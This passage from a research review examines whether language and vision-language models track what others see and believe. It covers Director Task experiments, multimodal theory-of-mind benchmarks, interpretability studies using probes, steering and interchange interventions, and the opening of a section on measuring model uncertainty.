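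Level 2 was harder. In another test, the model saw a picture from above of a person with two symbols on the floor, and had to report which number or letter the person would see on one side. The accuracy of o3 was 77 per cent when the person faced nearly the same way as the viewer, and 27 per cent when the person faced 90 to 135 degrees away. On simpler Level 2 questions, o3 and o4-mini did better when the person faced the same way or the opposite way than at angles in between. Prunty and colleagues suspect that the models swap left and right or turn a 6 into a 9 without working out what the person would see.

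Smaller open models mostly give the camera's view when asked what someone else sees. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 103 of them a card with a string such as "81" on it and a toy monkey on the far side, and asked what the monkey sees. The models gave the expected answer, "18", only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and gave the camera's view 76 per cent of the time. In a follow-up, 24 models recognised that the monkey's view was different 90 per cent of the time, but when the task was just to rotate the string, they were right only 26 per cent of the time. The answer key is questionable because it fits a card lying flat between the two viewers, while the paper describes an upright card with the monkey facing its back. From there, the monkey would see either no print or a mirror image.

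### Nine frontier models and twelve scenes

*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran a simpler Director Task on newer models in August 2026. Each picture shows three blocks on a table, a director on the far side and a partition that hides one block from her. If the partition hides the largest block and she says "move the largest block to the right", she must mean the middle-sized one. The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

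One prompt asked which blocks the director can see, and another asked which block to move. A third prompt asked both, with the question about her view first. These are the numbers of correct answers for the twelve scenes:

| Model | What the director sees | Which block to move | Which block to move, after the question about her view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
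| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine | 71.3% | 12.0% | 59.3% |

When the models were not asked about the director's view, they chose the hidden block 77.8 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues retested seven models with the partition removed or the director moved to the model's side of the table, and all seven chose the right block in at least 11 of the 12 scenes. The models could evidently see the blocks and follow the instruction. Adding a fourth block made little difference to six of the seven, so the number of blocks was probably not the problem. Some of the other mistakes were only about names, because the models had to answer with colours and tended to call a blue block "cyan".

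Zhang and colleagues also compare the models with people by subtracting their accuracy at moving the right block from their accuracy at judging what the director can see. The gap was 59 points for the nine models together, about 44 for adults in earlier studies, and between 59 and 72 for children and adolescents. The gap is a poor measure of how closely a model resembles people, because a model that does badly on both tasks can also have a small gap. Kimi K2.6 has a gap of 42 points, close to the adult figure, but it never moved the right block and was often wrong about what the director could see.

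### Animated triangles

The same nine models also took a test in which nobody gives instructions. Psychologists show people silent clips, about 20 seconds long, of two moving triangles. In some clips one triangle seems to coax or trick the other, in others one chases the other, and in the rest both drift at random. People describe what happens, and raters score each description for how much intention it attributes to the triangles (0 to 5) and how well it fits the clip (0 to 3).

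The models saw each clip as a grid of 16 numbered stills, and three language models did the rating. Zhang and colleagues measured how far a model's average scores, $I$ for intention and $A$ for fit, were from those of a human group, $I_h$ and $A_h$:

$$d = \sqrt{(I - I_h)^2 + (A - A_h)^2}$$

On the clips with coaxing and tricking, typical adults in a 2002 study averaged 4.3 and 1.7, and autistic adults averaged 2.9 and 0.5. The nine models averaged 2.31 and 0.94, a distance of 2.13 from the typical adults and 0.73 from the autistic adults. All nine were closer to the autistic adults, but on the Director Task eight had a gap closer to that of typical adults. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single human profile describes most of these models, and they warn against reading the distances as diagnoses.

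The tasks do demand different things. In the Director Task, a model has to set aside its own view when it acts, and the geometry of the scene determines what the director sees. With the triangles, it has to infer intentions from movement and mention them unprompted. Gemini 3.0 Pro was perfect on the Director Task but averaged only 2.9 for intention on the triangles. Gemini 3.5 Flash came closest to typical adults on the triangles, but in the Director Task it never moved the right block when it wasn't asked about the director's view.

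Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements, though. The Director Task comparison uses the gap that makes Kimi K2.6 look better, and when Zhang and colleagues added children and adolescents to the comparison, six of the nine models were closest to one of those groups. The triangle scores may reflect trouble reading movement from still frames. In four models, reversing the order of the frames barely changed the average score for intention (2.65 against 2.56), and a single frame still produced an average of 1.96. People watched the triangles move, so a model could score low because it missed the movement rather than because it failed to attribute an intention.

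### When a question about the view changes the move

The third column of the Director Task table suggests that models do better if someone first asks them what the director sees. Two months later, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, found the opposite. They drew 160 scenes with three or four numbered cubes, in which a partition always hides the largest from the director. The director says "move the largest block", and the prompt asks the model which number it will move. In one version, the prompt first asks which blocks the director can see, and everything else is identical. Each model answered each prompt five times per scene, for 800 replies. These are the percentages that chose the hidden block:

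| Model | Without the question | With the question | With the question and an added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8 | 82.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3 | 78.3 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9 | 41.8 | 2.5 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | not tested |

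The question made the six GPT models choose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often. Their answers about what the director sees were right roughly nine times in ten, so they often listed the blocks she could see correctly and then chose one she couldn't. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest GPT model in the study, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies with the question. Guo and colleagues did not test it without the question, but with so few errors, the question can have done little harm.

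Their explanation is that the question changes how the model interprets the request. Survey researchers have found a similar effect in people. Someone asked about their relationship and then about their life as a whole may leave the relationship out of the second answer because they have already covered it. This follows Grice's rule against saying more than the exchange requires. Similarly, because the first question here is about the director's view, the model may take the second to be about its own view.

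Several comparisons support this. Asking how many blocks are on the table changed the GPT models' rate by at most 5.4 points, so the cause is not just having to answer a question first. Stating which blocks the director could see had much less effect than asking, so the cause is not just having her view in the prompt either. In a version that asked three of the GPT models which block the director meant, the question about her view raised choices of the hidden block by at most 3.6 points. Changing the request to "Which number does the director want you to move?" lowered those choices by 12 to 76 points.

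Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning is consistent with this. With the question, the model took "the largest block" to mean the largest in its own view in 39 per cent of its reasoning traces, compared with 12 per cent without it. In one trace, it wrote that the phrase "likely means the largest among all blocks". In 318 of the 334 cases where it chose the hidden block, the model had noted in its trace that the director could not see that block, but it did not use this information when choosing.

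Whether this is a mistake depends on what the director knows, which the original prompt didn't specify. She might have seen the largest block before the partition went up, just as Ruth might have noticed the tiny cup before the cereal box hid it. Guo and colleagues added a sentence stating that the director doesn't know about the blocks she can't see, and so refers only to those she can. With this sentence, fewer than 1 per cent of replies reported her view correctly but still chose the hidden block. Without it, the six GPT models did this in between 11 and 83 per cent of replies. Each half of the sentence helped on its own, but less reliably.

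Even with the added sentence, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the correct block only 53 per cent of the time, mostly because it took "largest" to mean the block with the largest number on it. The sentence also makes the test easier in the way Rubio-Fernández's objection suggests. It gives the model a rule for which objects to ignore, as the human version without a director does, so a model can pass by following the rule without inferring it.

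### Why the two studies point opposite ways

GPT-5.5 took both tests. When first asked about the director's view, it chose the right block in 10 of 12 scenes in Zhang and colleagues' study and in 80 per cent of replies in Guo and colleagues' study. Without that question, it was right in none of the 12 scenes in the first study and in 93 per cent of replies in the second. The two studies' results therefore differ mainly when the question is left out.

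A likely reason is that the models in the first study had to answer at once, while those in the second could reason first. Such a model may never work out the director's view unless a question makes it write that view down. A model that reasons first can do this unasked, as Qwen3.8-27B did in 751 of the 800 traces where the question was left out. The question is then mostly unnecessary, but it can still change how the model interprets the request. This explanation would fit both results, but neither study ran the same prompts with reasoning on and off. Guo and colleagues note other differences, including the scenes, the wording and the use of digits instead of letters and colours, and say they cannot tell from their data which of them matters.

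Reasoning would not explain all of the results. In the first study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 hardly improved after the question, although both were usually right about the director's view when the prompt asked only about that. In the second, the effect was 12 points in GPT-5.6 Sol and 88 in GPT-5.6 Terra, and it was absent in Grok 4.6 and Muse Glimmer-30B. Nobody knows whether people would change their choices too. Guo and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models, so it is also unclear how common the effect is among the strongest models of late 2026.

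### A procedure with paired prompts

These results undermine a common way of testing models, which is to ask what another person sees or knows, then ask for an action, and treat a right answer followed by a wrong action as a failure to use the knowledge. SimpleToM avoids part of the problem by putting its questions in separate prompts. A tester who wants to know whether a model acts on another person's view can do the following:

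1. Draw scenes in which the other person's view changes the right answer, and vary which object is hidden. If it is always the largest, a model can succeed by always taking the second largest. Label the objects with letters, since a number can be mistaken for a size.
2. Ask for the action alone. This is the baseline.
3. Ask what the person can see and then for the action, without changing anything else in the prompt.
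4. Replace the question about the view with a control question, such as how many objects there are.
5. Add a sentence stating what the person knows and refers to. In a separate prompt, add an irrelevant sentence of similar length, because one of the GPT models responded even to that.
6. Mix all the prompts in one random order and repeat each several times. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the same model's results on the same prompt differed by up to 8.1 points between batches.
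7. Read the reasoning where the model provides it, and record which rule led to each choice. Whoever does this should not know which prompt produced the reasoning. The written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer.

The effect of asking is the difference between steps 3 and 2:

$$\Delta = P(\text{hidden object} \mid \text{question}) - P(\text{hidden object} \mid \text{no question})$$

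For GPT-5.6 Terra, this is 91.9 − 3.6 = 88.3 points. It counts every choice of the hidden object, whatever the model reports about the view, because there is no report to check when the prompt doesn't ask for one. The pattern of results then suggests what went wrong:

| Action alone | After the question about the view | With the knowledge stated | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The model acts on the other person's view in these scenes |
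| Right | Wrong | Right | The question changes how it reads the request |
| Wrong | Right | Right | It can use the view but needs a reminder |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | It can follow the rule but does not infer it, or it thinks the person may know about the hidden object |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | It may be misreading the picture or the words |

The most important column depends on how people will use the system. A robot that describes the user's view before it acts fits the second column better than the first. To test the model as a speaker instead of a listener, a tester can ask it to tell the director which block to pick up, then check whether the description fits only one of the blocks she can see.

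### Broader tests with images and video

The Director Task covers one kind of reasoning in one kind of scene. Other benchmarks add beliefs, goals, emotions and social conventions, but they make it harder to tell why a model failed. MMToM-QA (2024) combines videos of people in their homes with text and asks about their beliefs and goals. Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues report in *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) that GPT-4V recognised true beliefs well but failed systematically on false beliefs and goals. GPT-4V is too old for this result to show what current models can do. MoMentS (2025) uses film clips and multiple-choice questions about seven kinds of mental state. Zhang and colleagues point out that faces, dialogue and music in such clips may let a model answer correctly without reasoning about minds.

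Al Nazi and colleagues built their own test to cover more cultures. It has 5,095 multiple-choice questions about 394 pictures of rituals, gatherings and other social scenes. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and people checked them. They tested ten small open models released between 2023 and 2025. The best reached 93.9 per cent overall, but scores on false beliefs ranged from 19.2 to 83.0 per cent. The high scores may partly reflect the models' tendency to choose positive descriptions over negative ones.

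CoMMET has the most recent scores of these benchmarks. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CoMMET*, based it on a set of stories that psychologists use with children, and expanded it to 591 illustrated stories with 1,976 open-ended questions. A model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question about it correctly. For 399 of the stories, the text contains everything the model needs, while the other 192 also require the pictures:

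| | Text is enough (pictures shown) | Pictures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| People | 81.0% | 52.0% |

The human scores come from a subset of the stories. Chen and colleagues say that adults sometimes overthought a story or missed a detail, so their scores are not an upper limit. One Gemini model wrote the stories and another graded the answers, which might favour the Gemini model in the table. Even so, every model did much worse when it had to get information from the pictures.

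One item from the original children's test closely resembles the Director Task. A small, a medium and a large cookie are in a kitchen, but Marie's father can see only the small and medium ones. Marie asks him for "the big cookie", and the model has to predict which one he will pack. Most models chose the large one, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Chen and colleagues told them he packed the medium one and asked why, the models suggested the large cookie might be too big for a snack.

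CoMMET also gives the model feedback after some answers, as an adult might with a child. A hint such as "Mom didn't hear Leo" corrects a mistake before the next question, but it also supplies part of the reasoning the next question should test. Asking the later questions with and without the earlier ones would show how much of the score depends on the earlier ones.

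## Looking for belief representations inside the model

Researchers test whether a model represents what Ruth can see by examining the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They need the model's weights for this, so the studies below use open models, mostly small ones from 2023 to 2025. None of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

A language model passes the vectors for the tokens through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them. Within a layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers call the numbers at any point in this process activations. The activations at the last token determine the next word, so any record of Ruth's view that affects the model's answer must be somewhere in these numbers.

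### Reading a belief with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes to look for a character's belief separately from the facts:

1. Write pairs of stories. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other.
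2. Add a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and label it twice, once for whether it is true and once for whether Noor believes it.
3. Run the model on the story and the statement, and record the activations $x$ of one attention head at the last token.
4. For each label, find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that bring the following value close to 1 when the label is "yes" and close to 0 when it is "no":

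$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

5. Test the probe on stories that played no part in the fitting.

In Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model from 2023, probes on many attention heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing at what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate. On some heads, a single probe could distinguish all four combinations of whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it. A probe that detected only the words "does not see" would have failed, because the correct label also depends on the statement.

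In other designs, a probe can succeed by picking up the wording alone. Kwon (2026) guarded against this in *They Infer What You Meant*, a study of what users want when they share something they have made. Each message ended the same way ("Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."), and the sentence before it suggested that the sender wanted either recognition or blunt criticism. Kwon trained a probe on seven ways of phrasing each wish and tested it on the eighth. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (2024), the probe was right every time, while a classifier that saw only the words scored 48 per cent, about chance.

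The model's replies were much less reliable than the probe. When senders wanted recognition, only 65 per cent of the replies were consistent with that, and the rest offered unrequested feedback. A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract the information, but the model may not use it, or may use it only for something else.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether the information matters, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. One method, called steering, adds a vector to the activations while the model is producing its answer:

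$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is a direction, often taken from a probe's weights, $\sigma$ is how much the activations normally vary along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Any large push may disturb a model, so researchers compare the result with that of a push in a random direction.

Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral-7B in several directions and then asked what the character believed. These are the percentages of correct answers:

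| Direction of the push | Character's belief is true | Character's belief is false | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| "The character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| "This is not true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| "The character believes this, but it is not true" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

The direction for the character's belief alone had almost no effect, although probes could decode that belief. Only the combined direction made a large difference. It also helped with questions about what the character would do, raising accuracy on false beliefs from 30 to 40 per cent.

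The push may have worked by weakening a bias towards the facts, so that more answers depended on the information about the character. The last column matters because a model can improve on false beliefs just by contradicting the facts more often, which is mostly what happened with DeepSeek-7B. The same kind of push raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 47 to 74 per cent but lowered it on true ones from 73 to 63, and the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 per cent.

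Kwon's steering also shows that the layer where a probe reads information most accurately need not be the best one for changing the model's behaviour. A direction from layer 24, where the probe was most accurate, didn't produce the intended change. A direction from layer 30 raised the share of replies that respected the wish for recognition from 65 to 98 per cent, but at that strength it could also make the model ignore an explicit request for criticism.

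A more exact method, called an interchange intervention, is to run the model on two stories and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. If researchers know what the copied activations represent, they should be able to predict the model's new answer, even when it is wrong for both stories.

### One story, traced through the layers

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used interchange interventions to work out how Llama-3-70B-Instruct (2024) handles a story like this one. Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque jar with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains, and it answers "coffee". It does so in four steps:

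1. The model labels things by their order. Bob, the jar and the beer are the first character, object and drink, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are the second. The labels for characters and objects sit at those words in layers 20 to 34.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the word "coffee" carries copies of the labels for Carla and the cup, which work like an address. It also carries its own label, "second drink".
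3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their labels reach the last token as well. There the model matches them to the address at "coffee" and brings back the label "second drink".
4. The last token holds this label, and not yet the word, in layers 34 to 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses the label to find the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks because the model retrieves something it stored at an earlier word. To test this account, they ran the model on a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They then copied the activations at the last token into the run on the original story. When they copied from layers after 56, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 test cases, so the model had already retrieved the word by then. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong in both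 stories. The copied label meant "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. A familiar plot or a cue in the wording probably could not produce that answer.

Carla doesn't know what is in the jar, so the right answer to a question about the jar is "unknown". The answer changes if the story includes a sentence saying that she can observe Bob. The model then uses a third lookback, which connects that sentence with the later question and brings in information about Bob's action. Copying activations from a story in which she can see him changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. Exactly what this lookback retrieves is less certain, because it can't be determined from stories with only two characters.

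Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, and in stories from another dataset. But they wrote very regular stories for their own tests and traced only cases that the model answered correctly. The main stories also state who can see whom, so the model doesn't have to work that out from a scene.

On this account, the model stores who did what and works out what Carla believes only when a question mentions her. That could be a problem for a speaker, because nobody asks Omar what Ruth can see before he says "the small cup". It might also help explain why Gemini 3.5 Flash moved the right block in the Director Task only when a question about the director's view came first, although nobody has checked that model for lookbacks.

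### A mechanism that is not only for beliefs

Lookbacks explain how a model finds a value, but the model must also keep beliefs separate from facts. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using pairs of sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that models with 7 to 14 billion parameters use two separate components. The "slot" holds a colour, and the "router" acts at the question and determines whether the model gives the colour Anna believes the cup to be or its real colour.

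To test the router, they took part of the activations from a text in which someone held a belief about a different object in a third colour, and copied it into the run about the cup. The answer always switched from red to blue, never to the third colour, so the copied part carried an instruction to report the belief rather than information about a particular colour. They also removed the router from otherwise normal runs. In OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about beliefs fell from 95.6 per cent to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model relies on the router in ordinary use.

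The slot gives another reason to be cautious about probes. At the colour word, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct classified the colour as part of a belief or a fact with perfect accuracy. But the part of the activations that controls the answer barely distinguishes the two there, so someone relying on the probe alone would have looked for the distinction in the wrong place. In the base models tested, a change trained to alter answers about beliefs was 87 to 95 per cent as effective on answers about reality.

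*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, tested whether the mechanism also handles other contexts in which a thing can differ from reality, such as a painting, the past or an imagined situation. In three models of about 3 billion parameters, a router trained on one kind of context also worked on the others. These models seem to keep "Anna believes the flower is purple" separate from the facts in much the same way as "in the painting, the flower is purple".

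This needn't count against a learned listener model. Omar's list of what Ruth can see is still a list of what she can see, even if he keeps it in the same notebook as his shopping list. But a working belief mechanism is therefore not evidence of a special faculty for reasoning about minds. More specialised parts may exist too. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that investigates such mechanisms, reports "belief heads" in the Pythia models that nobody had designed. Disabling these heads confirmed their role, and their effect grew with the model's ability during training.

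### Attention heads in vision-language models

There is less evidence for models that take images. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GridToM, a dataset of short videos, seen from above, in which two agents move between three rooms. The task follows the story of Sally's marble. If one agent's door is open, the agent can see what happens outside and its belief stays true, but if the door is closed, its belief becomes false. In the main condition, the model also receives a written account of events.

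Probes on LLaVA-Next-Video-7B could read the agent's belief from many attention heads, from the middle layers to the last. The researchers then steered the most informative heads in that model and in Qwen2-VL-7B. For each question, guessing would be right half the time. These are the percentages of correct answers with video and text, before and after steering:

| Model | True belief | False belief | Both right |
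|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video-7B | 53.2 → 63.8 | 42.8 → 51.6 | 0.8 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 26.6 → 60.4 | 97.0 → 97.4 | 23.6 → 31.2 |
| People, for comparison | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

Steering raised the share of pairs on which LLaVA got both questions right from 0.8 to 22.0 per cent, which is still below the 25 per cent expected from tossing a coin for each question. Before steering, the model nearly always gave the same answer whether the door was open or closed. Steering made its answers vary more but didn't make them reliable. Qwen2-VL's gain on true beliefs is more convincing, although its last figure can't be right if all three columns cover the same pairs. A model that is right on 60.4 per cent of one half and 97.4 per cent of the other must get both right at least 57.8 per cent of the time.

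With video alone, steering raised the share of cases where the model got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right from 0.4 to 16.4 per cent in LLaVA and from 5.2 to 18.6 per cent in Qwen2-VL, but accuracy on single questions stayed close to chance. The text may therefore have supplied much of the information that the probes and steering relied on. GridToM also shows why the true-belief versions are needed. Given video and text, GPT-4o (2024) answered every false-belief question correctly but only 6.2 per cent of the true-belief ones, so it nearly always answered as if the door were closed.

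Several of the same researchers moved on to first-person videos of real activities, without written descriptions. *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) probed LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2.5-VL and found that heads in the middle layers best separated right from wrong answers about a person's goals, beliefs and next actions. Steering improved the models' answers. But a probe that can identify right answers isn't necessarily detecting a representation of belief. Part of the steering also aimed to make the models rely more on the video, so some of the improvement may come from better visual perception.

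### Units that respond to stories about minds

The third method comes from brain research. To find areas involved in theory of mind, neuroscientists scan people while they read stories about mental states and closely matched stories about something else, then look for areas that respond more to the stories about mental states. *On Emergent Social World Models* applied this method to language models to test whether theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning depend on the same parts of a model.

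The researchers first compared the accuracy of 48 text models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. Models that did better on theory of mind also tended to do better on pragmatics, with a correlation of 0.68. Larger models do better at most things, so model size could explain this correlation. However, among models of similar size and type, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than scores on general language tests did.

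They then looked for the responsible units, a unit being one of the numbers that a layer outputs. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to complete a sentence about where Tom will look first. In a matching control story, a bus company changes its times after printing a schedule, and the sentence is about the time on the printed copy. Both stories involve out-of-date information, but only the first involves a belief. For unpaired stories like these, each unit gets a score:

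$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_T - \bar{a}_C}{\sqrt{s_T^2/n_T + s_C^2/n_C}}$$

The bars mark the unit's average activation over the $n_T$ mental-state stories and the $n_C$ control stories, and $s_T$ and $s_C$ are the standard deviations of its activation in each set. A high score means the unit responds consistently more to stories about minds. The researchers selected the units with the most extreme significant scores, up to 1 per cent of the total, set them to zero and tested the model again. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of units whose activation differed least between the two kinds of story.

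They did this in 20 models, using four sets of stories about beliefs, communication, economic games and moral responsibility. The table gives the estimated loss of accuracy over all models and sets. The numbers are on the scale of the statistical model and are not percentage points:

| Effect of zeroing the theory-of-mind units | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
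| The same, beyond the harm from control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Harm to pragmatics | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| The same, beyond the harm from control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Harm to general language ability | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Harm to pragmatics, beyond the harm to general language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

Disabling the theory-of-mind units harmed pragmatic reasoning, but disabling the control units caused about three-quarters as much harm, so most of the loss came from general damage to the model. The last interval includes zero, so the experiment did not establish that disabling the theory-of-mind units harmed pragmatic reasoning more than general language ability.

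The researchers call their evidence "suggestive" and point out further problems. Zeroing the units did clearly more harm than the controls only for the sets about beliefs and economic games. The researchers were puzzled that the set about communication, which should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, did not have the predicted effect. Zeroing the units also harmed entity tracking, the ability to follow what happens to objects in a text, about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. GPT-5 wrote the stories based on examples used in brain studies, but nobody has tested the new ones on people in a scanner.

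The result on entity tracking fits with the lookbacks and the shared router, which also handle more than beliefs. Theory of mind and pragmatics may overlap in these models because both require tracking who did what to which object. This method can't confirm this, since it shows that a group of units matters but not what they compute.

### Using internal information to write better replies

*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) tried to make better use of such information in conversations where two people bargain over food, water and firewood. It used two copies of the same model. The first processed the conversation, and the second received activations from one of the first copy's layers and had to identify what each person wanted, believed and intended. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the second copy correctly identified one person's wishes 40.8 per cent of the time using activations from layer 2,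 but only 2.4 per cent of the time using those from layer 24. Li and colleagues conclude that the early layers hold most of the information about mental states.

That doesn't follow, because the second copy is a complete language model and could have worked out the wishes itself from early activations, which are still close to the words of the conversation. Layer 0 gave 37.4 per cent, nearly as much as layer 2. Later activations may contain the wishes in a form that the second copy can't use.

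They next trained a small number of added parameters in the early layers until the second copy answered these questions better, and then had it write the next line of the conversation. This method, which they call steering, is training with the right answers supplied. On a scale from 0 to 1, human ratings of the replies' theory-of-mind reasoning rose from 0.165 to 0.485 for Llama-3-8B, and from 0.140 to 0.565 for Qwen2.5-7B. Similar training spread over more layers reached only 0.310 and 0.235. So the choice of layers to train seems to matter, and a better internal account of a partner can improve what a model says. But this doesn't show that the original models had a good account and failed to use it.

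### What would count as a learned listener model

A network would have learned a listener model by itself if ordinary training had produced an explicit representation of what the listener sees or believes, and if that representation influenced how the network speaks to the listener. The studies support some of this:

| Requirement | In text | With images or video |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the other person's belief separately from the facts | Shown for characters in short stories | Shown in GridToM, with text alongside the video |
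| The information changes when the person's view changes | Shown when the text states who can see what | Weak evidence, from scenes with open and closed doors |
| Altering it changes answers in a predictable way | Shown, including answers that are wrong for both stories | Partly shown, with modest and unreliable gains |
| Altering it changes how the model speaks to a listener | Shown for what a user wants, but not for what a user sees or believes | Not shown |

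For text, this evidence is enough to reject the strongest form of the claim that models lack such representations. Some language models represent what a character knows, and those representations affect their answers. The gap is in the last row. Nearly all of these experiments ask the model about the beliefs of characters in a story, but a speaker has to use the listener's view without being asked about it.

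The cup scene suggests a direct test for a VLM. Researchers could show the model many photographs, some with the box hiding the tiny cup from Ruth and some without, and train a probe on its activations to distinguish the two cases. They would then ask the model to tell Ruth to pick up the middle-sized cup. When the tiny cup is hidden, "the small cup" is enough, because Ruth sees only the middle-sized cup and a larger one. Researchers would then change only the activations that represent her view, so that they match a scene in which she sees all three cups. The model's instruction should change to "the middle cup", while its answers about which cups are on the table should stay the same.

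## Testing whether a model notices ambiguity and its own uncertainty

Omar may know what Ruth can see and still not know which cup she means. If she can see two equally small cups, "the small cup" fits both, and he should ask her or mention both. A VLM in his place might pick one. It may have missed the second cup, noticed it but been too confident in its choice, or been unsure and answered anyway. The answer looks the same in each case, so testers also have to measure the model's uncertainty.

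### Measuring uncertainty

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. If it has to choose between "left", "middle" and "right" and assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its confidence is 0.7. This works best for one-word answers, because a longer answer can be worded in several ways and the probability is split among them. Testers also can't readily get these probabilities from commercial models.

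Researchers can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the number is generated text and may not match the probabilities the model assigned to its answer.

Another method is to ask the same question several times with some randomness and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this by meaning rather than by wording. As *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains, it puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in group $k$, the entropy is

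$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0. Seven answers of "pouch" and three of "bag" give 0.88 bits, and five of each give 1 bit.

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy. Suppose a model answers ten questions and reports its confidence each time:

| Reported confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
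| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{\ell} \frac{|B_\ell|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_\ell) - \text{conf}(B_\ell)\big|$$

$B_\ell$ is a group of answers with similar confidence and $N$ is the total number of answers. Here the error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 points. The model is overconfident in both groups, but its confidence is still useful because it was right more often when it was more confident.

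A model that reported 60 per cent every time would have a calibration error of zero, since six of the ten answers are right, but its confidence wouldn't show which answers to check. The AUC measures how well a model's uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. The model in the table scores 0.71, and the one that always reports 60 per cent scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

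None of these measures shows where the uncertainty comes from. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual division into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model does not know. Better training can reduce only the epistemic part. To separate the two, researchers can fix the interpretation and see how much uncertainty is left. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a method that does this:

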